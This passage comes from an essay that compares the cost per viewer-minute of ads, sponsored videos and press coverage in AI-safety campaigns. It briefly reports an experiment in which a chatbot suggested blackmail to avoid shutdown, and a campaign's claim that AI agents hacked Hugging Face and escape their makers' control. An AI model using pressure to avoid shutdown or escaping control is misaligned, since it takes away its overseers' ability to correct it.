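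The larger problem is that the two ads Combs describes do not concern extinction or superintelligence. In one, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". In the other, the narrator praises the hands that built America, and the ad ends with a request that viewers "regulate AI". Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign. By the definition used here, the ads bought attention to AI and its present harms, but little or no attention to AI risk.

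If FLI wanted to win support for regulation, it had good reason to choose these subjects. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. FLI's two ads closely match those two larger worries. FLI also warns about superintelligence elsewhere, most prominently in its October 2025 letter, so it may see the ads as part of a broader effort.

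Miotti and colleagues think this approach is a mistake. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes in its first year, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk, and it now considers it a failure if staff spend time on job losses. Environmentalism gained enormous public attention, but the group thinks it lost focus, picked up unrelated causes and ended up opposing useful measures such as nuclear power. ControlAI fears that people with only a vague dislike of AI will accept half-measures that leave companies free to build superintelligence.

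The disagreement depends on whether voters who want regulation because of chatbots would also support stopping superintelligence. If they would, FLI's ads may have helped ControlAI's cause at no cost to ControlAI. If they wouldn't, the ads would have done little for that cause, even if each voter saw them 37 times. Protect What's Human can't settle this, because FLI advertised only one kind of message.

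### What sponsored videos reached

ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

The comparison makes sponsorship look slightly better than it is, since few people subscribe to a campaign group's channel and ControlAI may not have tried hard to build one. But it shows that the group was paying to reach an audience that a creator had spent years gathering. *SciShow* covers many scientific topics, so its viewers are more likely to be new to the subject of AI risk than people who read press coverage of a Senate hearing on AI.

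The amount ControlAI paid doesn't appear to be public. At the $9 CPM for ordinary YouTube ads, 3.4 million views would cost about $31,000, and at $23, the top of the range, they would cost about $78,000. The actual price may have been higher, because a creator who devotes much of a video to a sponsor's subject gives it far more time than a skippable ad does and probably charges more as a result.

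The two videos are also unlikely to be typical, because ControlAI has done 14 collaborations and has an interest in mentioning the ones that did best. If the other 12 averaged 200,000 views, which is a guess, the mean for all 14 would be about 410,000. A donor deciding whether to fund more sponsored videos should want the view count and cost of all 14.

A video's success also depends on things a sponsor can't buy. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and he says the video went on to get 10 million views. That is about three times the total for ControlAI's two sponsored videos, although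 his channel has just over 300,000 subscribers. We have only Spartz's word that the new title made the difference, and YouTube might have started recommending the video anyway. Still, if one word can matter that much, a sponsor who pays a fixed fee in advance risks getting few views for the money.

ControlAI has worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Such a title may attract people who would never open a policy report. It could also make the warning look like clickbait, particularly to viewers who already suspect that the danger is hype, and view counts don't measure that effect.

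A sponsor doesn't fully control the creator's opinion either. Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. Penn State Extension's rule that a campaign decides the content of its paid media therefore fits a sponsored video less well than a television spot. ControlAI paid for access to Green's viewers, and he remained free to disagree with its main claim. Giving up that control may be worth it, since viewers have more reason to trust someone who isn't just reading a script. On his personal channel, Green has also interviewed Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without sponsorship, and those videos are earned media.

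Views of the two sponsored videos equal less than 2% of the roughly 200 million impressions that ControlAI claims in the United States. The rest must have come from online ads, social media posts and other material, but the group doesn't separate paid from unpaid reach. The percentage understates the videos' importance because many viewers probably watched *SciShow* for several minutes.

The trailer for *The AI Doc* has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, about 70 times the number of tickets the film sold in its first ten days. Distributors often pay for trailers to run before other videos, so the film's backers may have bought many of those views. If so, far more people saw the advertising than the film. That is normal for a documentary, and the advertising's reach may matter more to a campaign than ticket sales do.

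### MIRI's terms and conditions

MIRI launched Do Not Accept with an agency called Don't Panic by 10 November 2026, two months after Coxon's resignation. The campaign's premise is that AI companies have signed the public up to terms that nobody agreed to. *Do not accept*, the campaign's website, lists five of them, including that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control and that the technology "will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can click to refuse the terms and give their name and email address to be counted. The campaign's budget and audience don't appear to be public.

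The first criticism came from within the AI safety community. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the film is unlikely to convince anyone new to the subject. It uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it, and some viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The film also stirs people's feelings about human extinction and asks them to oppose superintelligence, but never explains how superintelligence would lead to extinction. In rcc's view it therefore convinces people only that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Viewers would have to visit the website to hear the argument, and they have little reason to do so because the film gives them no reason to worry.

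The website addresses part of this criticism. Under the first term, MIRI describes the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the second, it compares training an AI to breeding an animal, because developers can't simply program how the system thinks. A reader could work out from these why a much more capable AI might be dangerous. But under the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, MIRI relies heavily on the names of people who signed the 2023 statement and on a similar letter and a poll. These show that many people are worried, but do less to explain why. Most newcomers will question the step from an AI escaping control to everyone dying, and MIRI gives that step less support than the others.

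Two replies defended the film. Caleb Biddulph thought many people already distrust AI companies and know of murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*, so an emotional appeal can come first and the argument later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because Americans expect people who care about an issue to advertise, and a lack of ads suggests that few do. rcc replied to Biddulph that emotional appeals have a place, but that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about made-up answers, which makes *The Terminator* seem far-fetched. Forum readers rated the original post as worth reading, but their votes leaned towards disagreement.

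I think rcc is right about the film but probably too pessimistic about the audience. Most respondents to September's Quinnipiac poll were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, so the connection between AI and extinction can't be strange to most Americans. Many may still be unable to explain it, and a film that assumes it won't help them. Everyone in the forum discussion already knew the argument, so they are poor judges of how it looks to newcomers. MIRI could test this cheaply by showing the film to a few hundred strangers and asking them what superintelligence is and why anyone fears it.

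Of the channels MIRI planned to use, cinemas suit the film's approach better than New York billboards. People in a cinema can't skip an ad, and there is time for a sentence or two of explanation. People walking past a billboard look at it for a few seconds, so it can carry little more than a slogan and a web address. Billboard companies usually estimate audiences from traffic past the billboard, which measures how many people could have seen the ad. For either channel, the website's count of refusals will probably be the best evidence of active attention, but people who arrive through MIRI's newsletter will inflate it.

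### Cheap clicks on Reddit

The AI Safety and Governance Fund advertises long posts on Reddit that explain why AI might kill everyone. The fund claims that about 5% of people who see the posts click on them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% for ordinary Reddit ads, and that each click costs as little as 10 cents and always less than 50 cents. These figures come from AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a website the fund shares with a sister institute.

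The price per click and the click rate give a rough cost per thousand impressions (CPM). At a 5% click rate, a thousand impressions bring 50 clicks, which would cost $5 at 10 cents each and $25 at 50 cents each. That is close to YouTube's range of $3 to $23, so the fund's low cost per click comes from its high click rate, not from unusually cheap ad space. An advertiser who paid $5 for a thousand impressions and got an ordinary click rate of 0.4% would get four clicks at $1.25 each.

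"As low as" 10 cents per click describes the best result, and the 5% average may not come from the same ads. A click on a long post may also mean only that someone opened it to read the rest, a weaker sign of interest than visiting a campaign's website. The total spending and number of clicks don't seem to be public. The click rate from a $500 test can easily fall when a group spends $500,000, because Reddit's software shows an ad first to the people most likely to click. The fund says it wants to expand, so its donors most need to know the rate at higher spending.

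Reddit users can vote and comment on ads, which gives the fund evidence of their reactions that a television advertiser lacks. About three-quarters of the votes on its posts are upvotes, whereas the fund says most Reddit ads get more downvotes than upvotes. It also reports a share rate of 5% to 6%. If that is the percentage of people clicking on a post who then share it, a thousand impressions would produce about three shares. A small part of the attention the fund buys therefore leads to earned media.

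The fund also runs a chatbot that argues for taking the danger seriously, and uses ads to bring in some of its users. The fund reports that users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds. That average includes only people who chose to answer, and surveys would be needed to tell whether such messages persuade anyone for long. The chatbot probably holds people's attention longer than an ad does, since they have to keep typing to use it.

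Unpaid staff make the campaign look cheaper than it is. Nobody at the fund draws a salary, including people who work full-time, so donations go to ads, running the chatbot and copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for influential people. At the $150,000 salary assumed earlier, two full-time volunteers would be giving $300,000 a year in labour. If their ads cost 25 cents a click, that would buy 1.2 million more clicks. The fund's method may still be efficient, but a group that had to pay its staff couldn't copy it at the same price.

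### What AI companies spend on the same viewers

AI companies also advertise to the public, on a scale none of these groups can approach. *AI brands are pumping ad dollars into linear TV* (Kim, 2026) gives estimates from the advertising tracker iSpot of their spending on linear television, meaning scheduled broadcast and cable channels.

| Company | 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
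| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |
| Total | $399.3 million | $266.3 million |

The five companies spent an average of $2.4 million a day in the first 110 days of 2026. At that rate, they would spend FLI's maximum of $8 million in a little over three days, and the $16 million a year that ControlAI wants for advertising in less than a week. A 30-second slot at the 2026 Super Bowl cost about $8 million. Seven AI platforms bought Super Bowl ads that year, compared with one in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement*.

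The daily average probably overstates the pace for the rest of the year, because the Super Bowl falls in February. Kim says Google's total covers only its AI products. Meta and Microsoft also sell many other things, so some of their spending may be unrelated to AI.

The 2025 figures agree with another report. eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $333.6 million for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity, up 43% from 2024. Kim's totals for the first four add up to exactly that, so Perplexity's share must have been close to zero. The two reports evidently rest on the same iSpot data and should count as one estimate.

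Online spending is probably the better comparison for ControlAI and the Reddit campaign. The same five companies spent an estimated $426 million on digital ads in 2025, more than triple the year before. Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that all AI brands together spent $424 million on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending rose nearly thirteenfold in a year, and OpenAI's rose ninefold. The quarterly total seems to include some television, so adding it to iSpot's figures would count some spending twice.

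Sites such as YouTube sell much of their advertising by auction, so a rival bidder can raise the price a campaign pays. AI companies are unlikely to raise it much, though, because their $424 million a quarter is less than 1% of the more than $250 billion a year that advertisers spend online in the United States. Their ads matter more because they compete to shape what people think of AI. Someone who sees ControlAI's ad ten times in a year may also see dozens of ads in which a chatbot helps a family plan its new home.

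Gartner analyst Nicole Greene told Kim that the companies were advertising to build trust because they face "an uphill battle". So far the money doesn't seem to have made AI popular. Marketing Brew called reactions to the Super Bowl's AI ads "sharply negative", although EMARKETER found that those ads beat beer and car brands for engagement. In a Pew survey from June 2025, only 10% of American adults were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life. That survey came before most of this spending, and some later surveys have found growing belief in the benefits of AI tools. But if hundreds of millions of dollars have bought the companies plenty of attention and so little goodwill, a small campaign shouldn't expect the people who see its ads to be easily persuaded.

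Political spending widens the gap further. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors who oppose strict regulation support super PACs, American groups that can raise unlimited money for election advertising. These super PACs call the AI safety community "doomers". Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that the money going to both camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. Her objection applies to FLI too, even though its ads were about harms closer to her concerns than extinction is.

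Some company advertising also draws attention to AI risk. In July 2026, Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions", which implies that AI could kill everyone, according to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026). By 20 April that year, Anthropic had already spent more than two and a half times FLI's maximum budget on television, so its commercial may have exposed more people to this idea than the ads from FLI, ControlAI, MIRI and the Reddit campaign did.

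## How much attention does a dollar buy on each side?

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed comparing communication projects by the viewer-minutes they produce per dollar. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, and Abramovitch helps decide which projects get its money. They wanted to estimate how much each AI safety organisation achieves per dollar, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does in global health. They began with YouTube because view counts are public. Abramovitch explains the method in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

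### Counting viewer-minutes

For each video, Abramovitch multiplied the number of views by the length and by the average share that viewers watched. He asked creators for that share and otherwise assumed a third. He then divided the total by the channel's cost, counting any unpaid work at the salary the creator could earn elsewhere.

A reader did the same calculation for Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*. The 27-minute film had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, total watch time was about 4.56 million minutes. Shepherd had won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute, and dividing the watch time by that sum gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

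The prize is a poor estimate of the film's cost. Michaël Trazzi, the hunger striker, who also makes videos about AI, thinks Shepherd spent less than $20,000 and possibly less than $10,000. At $10,000, the film would have received 456 minutes per dollar. But if she spent $20,000 and also put in unpaid work worth $50,000, which is a guess, the total cost would be $70,000 and the film would have received 65 minutes per dollar.

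Abramovitch also subtracts a channel's income from its costs. He put the podcast Cognitive Revolution's costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, for a net cost of $250,000. This is sensible for a donor, who wants to know how much outside money a channel needs, but it doesn't measure what the attention cost to produce. A podcast that broke even would appear to get its audience for nothing.

### What the quality weights do

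Abramovitch multiplies the minutes by three weights, because he thinks some minutes matter more than others:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world scores 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, measured against the average video by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. A donor who would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video should give that other video 0.25. Qm is how closely the message matches the one the donor wants to spread, from 1 for an exact match to −1 for the opposite message.

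A video with 100,000 viewer-minutes, an audience weight of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.8 has 160,000 quality-adjusted minutes.

Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He compared this with paying people to watch, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar at the average global income of about $6 an hour. A dollar spent promoting a video on YouTube would buy about 8 minutes, as would a dollar spent on a 30-second Super Bowl ad that cost $8 million and reached 120 million viewers. He tripled the Super Bowl figure to 24 because the viewers were mostly American.

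Abramovitch's estimate of the viewing time a dollar buys through YouTube ads seems too low, because it assumes a price of 3 cents for each 15-second view, or $30 per thousand views. At the typical price of $9 per thousand, a dollar buys 28 minutes if people watch for 15 seconds on average and 9 minutes if they skip after five. Good channels still do much better, but some of their advantage comes from the weights.

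Trazzi's TikTok clips show how much the weights matter. He calculated that they had produced 160 unweighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1, which would reduce that to 16 quality-adjusted minutes, about the same as advertising. Trazzi estimated the weight at 1, which would keep the figure at 160. He had an obvious interest in a higher score, but he supplied data on his viewers' ages and countries that Abramovitch didn't have.

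Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 after asking about 50 people, mostly at AI safety gathering places in San Francisco, which video makers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety partly because of him. Their answers are good evidence about recruiting researchers, but a campaign trying to reach the public should probably value a shop worker's attention as much as a computer science student's, so unweighted minutes are better for comparing videos with advertisements and news.

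### Errors in the data, and a different ranking

Several of the channels' figures changed after their creators read the post. Trazzi pointed out that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. The podcast had about 1 million. Trazzi also said some podcasts had bought part of their audience through ads. Abramovitch replied that this was fine because the ads are part of the cost.

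Miles said the estimate of 31.6 million viewer-minutes for his work was far too low. His own channel had 46 million, and his appearances on Computerphile, a channel about computing, brought the total to about 144 million. He had received around $300,000 in grants, while Abramovitch had assumed $1 million, a figure meant to include unpaid work. The Computerphile minutes seem a mixed case, since somebody else paid to build that audience.

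Michael Dickens, another reader, thought the unit was wrong because the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The last column of the table converts his figures into a cost per thousand views, for comparison with advertising.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Cost per thousand views |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | $4.60 |
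| AI in Context | 36 | $28 |
| AI Species | 35 | $29 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | $43 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | $143 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | $200 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | $1,000 |

At $9 per thousand, a dollar buys 111 ad impressions, so only Trazzi's clips beat advertising on views per dollar. Rational Animations, which spent $4.4 million on carefully animated films, got fewer than a twentieth as many views per dollar as ads would have. By minutes watched, most of these channels do better than ads. The advantage of making videos over buying ads therefore depends on whether long viewing is worth more than a brief look.

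Abramovitch believes that the value of a view grows almost in proportion to the time spent watching. He said he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one. The longer video would total 300 to 360 million viewer-minutes, versus 200 million for the shorter one, so even he seems to allow for some decline in value per minute.

Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, said that a sponsor typically pays $30,000 to $70,000 for a place in a long video with a million views, and that views of short clips are worth 10 to 100 times less. Advertisers check whether their ads produce sales, so these prices are decent evidence that long videos influence viewers more than short clips do. But it may take less time to make someone aware of a danger than to make them buy something.

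### Watching is not acting

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi mainly criticises viewer-minutes for leaving out what people do afterwards. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video urging viewers to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and led to many fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations.

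ControlAI's overall rate is about one supporter contacting a lawmaker for every 6,700 impressions, so the Siliconversations video did roughly 170 times better. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a single viewer may have emailed several politicians, and people who chose to watch a video about contacting politicians were unusually willing to do it. But correcting for this is unlikely to close such a large gap. Trazzi thinks the video did better because Siliconversations spent all of it asking viewers to contact politicians, while most creators leave the request to a link.

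He therefore suggested replacing minutes with views multiplied by the rate at which viewers do what the video asks. He then doubted this formula, since a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. He proposed two more weights, for originality and for how neglected a format is. These would make the formula more complete but less useful, because nobody has good data on either.

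Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out when its aim is to prevent malaria. This objection matters to anyone using the method to decide what to fund. Viewer-minutes are still the best unit available for measuring attention alone, but they don't measure concern or action.

### Pricing a resignation as an advertisement

The method could in principle cover Coxon's resignation, but marketers have an older way of valuing free coverage, called the advertising value equivalent (AVE). Open University Business School's *Barcelona Principles 3.0* explains that AVE is what a company would have paid for the space that an article took up.

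Spartz put YouTube's rates for long videos at $3 to $10 per thousand views. At those rates, the 170 million views of Coxon's thread would be worth about $0.5 million to $1.7 million, well below the $8 million maximum of the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign. But Spartz seems to have based his figures on what creators receive, which is less than advertisers pay. The next table uses prices closer to what a campaign would pay.

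| Where a campaign buys the views | Price per thousand | 170 million views |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok ads | $5 to $15 | $0.85 million to $2.6 million |
| YouTube ads, typical | $9 | $1.5 million |
| YouTube ads, full range | $3 to $23 | $0.5 million to $3.9 million |
| Super Bowl spot | $67 | $11.3 million |

The TikTok prices come from Trazzi's Manifund funding application, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*. X sells advertising by auction and has no fixed price, so TikTok, also a scrolling feed, is probably the closest match. Television is a much worse match, because a Super Bowl viewer sees 30 seconds of film on a large screen. The result depends almost entirely on the price chosen, since the television price puts the thread above the advertising campaign's maximum and every other price puts it below.

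It is also a mistake to compare the thread's value with the campaign's budget, because the value is a hypothetical price and the budget is money that somebody might really spend. The fair comparison is between audiences. The $8 million maximum would buy about five times as many YouTube impressions as Coxon's thread had views, and $500,000, the lowest plausible sum, would buy about a third as many.

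Even that comparison treats an impression and a view as the same thing, though a view on X may mean only that the post scrolled past on someone's phone. If each view lasted five seconds, as guessed earlier, people spent about 14 million minutes on the thread. At two seconds a view, the total would be 6 million minutes, and at one minute a view, 170 million.

The price also leaves out Coxon's interviews and the rest of the coverage that followed. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance of AI killing everyone at 70% unless governments or companies intervened, which gave reporters another story. As a made-up example, if 10 million people each spent three minutes on this coverage, it added 30 million minutes of attention, twice as many as the thread. The coverage may easily have been worth more than the post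 that started it.

### Why the public-relations trade rejects these sums

Public relations practitioners have been trying to abandon AVE for years. In 2010, practitioners from 33 countries met in Barcelona and agreed on the Barcelona Principles, a set of rules for measuring communication. One rule was that AVE is not the value of communication. The fourth version, which the trade's international measurement association, AMEC, launched in Vienna in 2025, goes further. It calls AVE an invalid measure that nobody should use and tells practitioners to measure outcomes and impact instead, according to AMEC's *Introducing the refreshed Barcelona Principles 4.0* (2025).

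Wadds Inc.'s *Leadership means confronting the systemic measurement crisis in public relations* explains that agencies often multiply the advertising price by an arbitrary number, on the theory that readers believe journalists more than advertisers. A multiplier of three would raise the thread's $1.5 million to $4.5 million without any new information about who read it. That multiplier might be right if a minute of news changed three times as many minds as a minute of advertising, but advertising rates are not evidence of how many minds either one changes.

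The Conference Board's *RIP Ad Value Equivalency* adds that a client can earn a huge AVE from a passing mention on a popular television programme that its intended audience doesn't watch. By this measure, a comedian's joke about killer robots would count as much as an interview with Hinton in the same slot, and a hostile review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would count in the book's favour.

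These objections are more convincing because they come from people whose work AVE makes look good. An agency that can tell a client it earned $11 million of free advertising has good reason to keep doing so. Many clients still want the figure. New Digital Age published an agency's account of two unrelated clients asking for it within a few months of each other, and Wadds Inc. says companies selling measurement software support the Barcelona Principles while continuing to offer AVE. Scholz (2011), in *The several premature autopsies of AVE*, was already mocking announcements of its death a year after the Barcelona meeting.

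Advertising value equivalency (AVE) estimates how much a campaign would have to pay for the same number of impressions. Using it this way is reasonable, with a range of prices and no multiplier, but it doesn't measure what the coverage was worth or what it cost.

Advertisers have similar doubts about their own figures. IAB (2025), the industry body for online advertising, warns that impressions and reach lose their strategic value unless advertisers also measure what people do after seeing an ad. The Media Rating Council, which audits audience measurement in the United States, states in a standard that a viewable ad is not proof that anyone was present or saw it (TV Technology, *MRC Releases Final Version of Standards for Outcomes Measurement and Data Quality*). Bought impressions are therefore no better evidence of attention than views on X.

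### Estimates for each case

The following table gives viewer-minutes per dollar without quality weights. Each row has a low and a high estimate.

| Case | Type | Low | High | What separates the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads at $9 per thousand | Paid | 9 | 28 | Viewers watch for 5 seconds or for 15 |
| Super Bowl spot | Paid | 4 | 8 | Half the audience pays attention, or all of it |
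| ControlAI's two best-known sponsored videos | Paid | 48 | 111 | Sponsorship at $70 or $30 per thousand views |
| *Writing Doom* | Paid, through a prize | 65 | 456 | Total cost of $70,000 or $10,000 |
| AI in Context's first two videos | Owned | 144 | 525 | The second video or the first |
| Newspaper and magazine articles | Earned | 25 | 254 | One in ten of the estimated readers read the article, or all of them |
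| Coxon's thread | Earned | 7 | 1,900 | Whether his own losses count |

I assume the sponsored videos were 10 minutes long and that people watched a third of each. At Spartz's sponsorship rates, ControlAI would have paid $102,000 to $238,000 for the 3.4 million views, about three times the estimate based on ordinary YouTube ads.

AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. It spent about $160,000 on its first long video, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours. The second cost about $174,000, and people watched it for 419,000 hours.

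The 254-minute figure for articles comes from the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that has placed articles about AI in outlets such as *Time* and the *South China Morning Post*. He assumed that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 on a long one. He based the number of readers mostly on circulation and said it might be too high. It almost certainly is, because few people who buy a newspaper read every article in it.

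The founder's other figures also give reason to doubt the 254. He said the articles had convinced about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk, with an average conversion rate of 22%. That implies about 8 million readers, who would have spent 8 to 17 million minutes at his reading times. Dividing by 254 gives total costs of only about $30,000 to $66,000, which seems very little for an organisation that had been doing this for four years. He may have left out some of its costs or calculated the conversions differently.

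Coxon's row has the widest range because it isn't clear whose costs to count. If we count only the time of the people who advised him, the cost was perhaps $7,500, and each dollar bought 1,900 minutes of attention. If we also count his unvested stock, at an invented value of $2 million, each dollar bought 7 minutes, slightly less than a Super Bowl ad. The director of a campaign group would leave out the stock because the group didn't pay for it, but someone estimating the total cost to everyone involved would include it.

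Nobody knows how many minutes people spent reading coverage of the pause letter, the book and the February march, but we can calculate how many it would have taken to match YouTube ads at the higher estimate of 28 minutes per dollar.

| Case | Estimated cost | Minutes needed to match ads |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | $250,000 to $5.25 million | 7 million to 147 million |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | $0.8 million to $6 million | 22 million to 168 million |
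| London march, February 2026 | About $19,000 | 530,000 |

The letter probably passed the lower figure, since seven million people reading about it for one minute is a modest audience for a story covered worldwide. The higher figure assumes a full year of the Future of Life Institute's staff costs, so the letter didn't need to pass it. The march would have needed about half a million people to read a one-minute story, which is possible with three national publications but far from certain. The book is the hardest to judge. If its authors' interviews had 3 million views of 20 minutes each, they easily passed the lower figure but fell well short of the higher one.

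### Correcting the estimates

An estimate based on Coxon should also include the people whose resignations drew little attention. The six resignations compared earlier had about 180 million views in total, assuming a million for each of the three without a count. At five seconds a view, that is 15 million minutes. If each person needed $7,500 of help, the total cost was $45,000, and the average was 333 minutes per dollar, down from 1,900 for Coxon alone. The median resignation, with a million views, got only 11 minutes per dollar, about the same as an ad.

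Including the cost of groundwork reduces the figure further. Coxon's advisers took years to get to know one another and build an audience on X. Adding an arbitrary $50,000 per resignation for this raises the total to $345,000 and lowers the average to 43. But advertisers also rely on groundwork. ControlAI's ads would persuade fewer people if scientists hadn't spent years developing the argument and company heads hadn't signed a statement about extinction. Groundwork that helps both sides makes little difference to the comparison, so only the part specific to resignations should count against them.

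AI was already in the news in September, and without Coxon some reporters would have found another way to write about the danger. If half of the attention would have happened anyway, the average drops to 22 minutes per dollar, which is within the range for YouTube ads. This correction is smaller for ads, because few people who see an ad on a cooking video would otherwise have spent that time reading about superintelligence. But the people ads reach may already have heard the message.

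Adding the television and press coverage raises the estimate again. If it brought another 28 million minutes, twice as many as Coxon's thread, the corrected figure would be about 63. Most of these inputs are guesses, so 63 is no better established than 22. Still, a few reasonable assumptions can remove more than nine-tenths of the apparent advantage.

The same correction applies to sponsored videos. If all 14 of ControlAI's collaborations averaged 410,000 views, as guessed earlier, and ControlAI paid the same fee for each in advance, it got 12 to 27 minutes per dollar instead of 48 to 111. The real figure is probably a little higher, since some collaborations were free. A commenter on the forum similarly argued that anyone judging whether videos are worth funding has to include the YouTube channels that collapsed, whereas Abramovitch studied those that survived.

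Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the main channels, so adding up the channels' views would count the same people several times. This matters less for Coxon's thread or a science programme like *SciShow*, where most of the audience was probably new to the subject.

The thread got nearly nine-tenths of its views in two days, and an ad stops reaching people when the money runs out, but a good video can keep attracting viewers for months. After 80,000 Hours released its second video, the first still got more views on most days. The host of Doom Debates complained that Abramovitch's ranking left out such growth and was therefore unfair to young channels. Abramovitch refused to include forecasts because every creator would argue that their own channel was about to grow quickly. That seems right for a ranking, but it can lead donors to reject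 a promising new channel.

A campaign can also spread its ads over several months so that the same people see the message repeatedly, while a viral post reaches many people once. The figures above don't measure how long people remembered what they saw.

### What the next dollar buys

All these figures are averages over money already spent, but a donor needs to know the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar would buy. Abramovitch acknowledges this limitation of his method.

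For advertising, the average dollar and the next dollar buy fairly similar amounts of attention at first. A group that buys 100,000 impressions on YouTube can buy 100,000 more at nearly the same price. The difference grows with scale. Miotti and colleagues expect thirty times the spending to bring only ten to fifteen times the impressions. If impressions rise with spending raised to a fixed power, that power is between 0.68 and 0.80 (30^0.68 ≈ 10 and 30^0.80 ≈ 15), and the next dollar always buys 68% to 80% as many impressions as the average dollar so far. At the larger budget, the average dollar buys a third to a half as many impressions as it did at the start, so the next dollar buys only about 23% to 40% of that starting number. If the initial price were $9 per thousand impressions, the last impressions would cost $23 to $40 per thousand.

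Videos are less predictable. Before releasing its second long video, the AI in Context team warned in the forum discussion that it expected a lot of regression to the mean, the tendency for an exceptional result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The second video got 144 minutes per dollar, which is still a very good result but just over a quarter of what the first got. Trazzi's clips were steadier. In his Manifund application, he predicted a best case of about $4 per thousand views, and by Dickens's figures the actual cost was $4.60.

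A larger programme for creators would face the same uncertainty. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the first Frame Fellowship produced more than 260 pieces that had an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks, or about 27,000 each. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a similar programme with 20 fellows, claims that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. That is an average for existing work, probably drawn from Abramovitch and Chen's data, and new creators might not match it.

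For earned media, the difference between average and marginal attention per dollar is much greater, because nobody can produce a resignation on demand. Paying a researcher to quit would also destroy the credibility that made Coxon's warning worth reporting. A donor can instead pay for preparation, such as a press officer or an adviser who helps people leave AI companies and explain their reasons.

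Employing such an adviser for a year would cost $150,000, the salary assumed earlier. The same money spent on YouTube ads at 28 minutes per dollar would bring 4.2 million minutes of attention. If another post like Coxon's would bring 14 million minutes, the adviser would have to raise the chance of one that year by 30 percentage points to match the ads. If press coverage of the post added another 28 million minutes, 10 points would be enough, or about 3 points if the ads brought only 9 minutes per dollar.

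It is hard to say whether an adviser could raise the chance by that much. Coxon decided to leave before he asked anyone for advice, so help could only have changed how many people heard about it. Someone with less confidence, or a family to support, might stay silent without help, so the chance of a large audience would depend much more on the adviser. But the last two years of resignations include only one on Coxon's scale, and a group that hired an adviser would most likely get a few posts with about a million views each for its $150,000.

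## Does press coverage raise concern more than advertising does?

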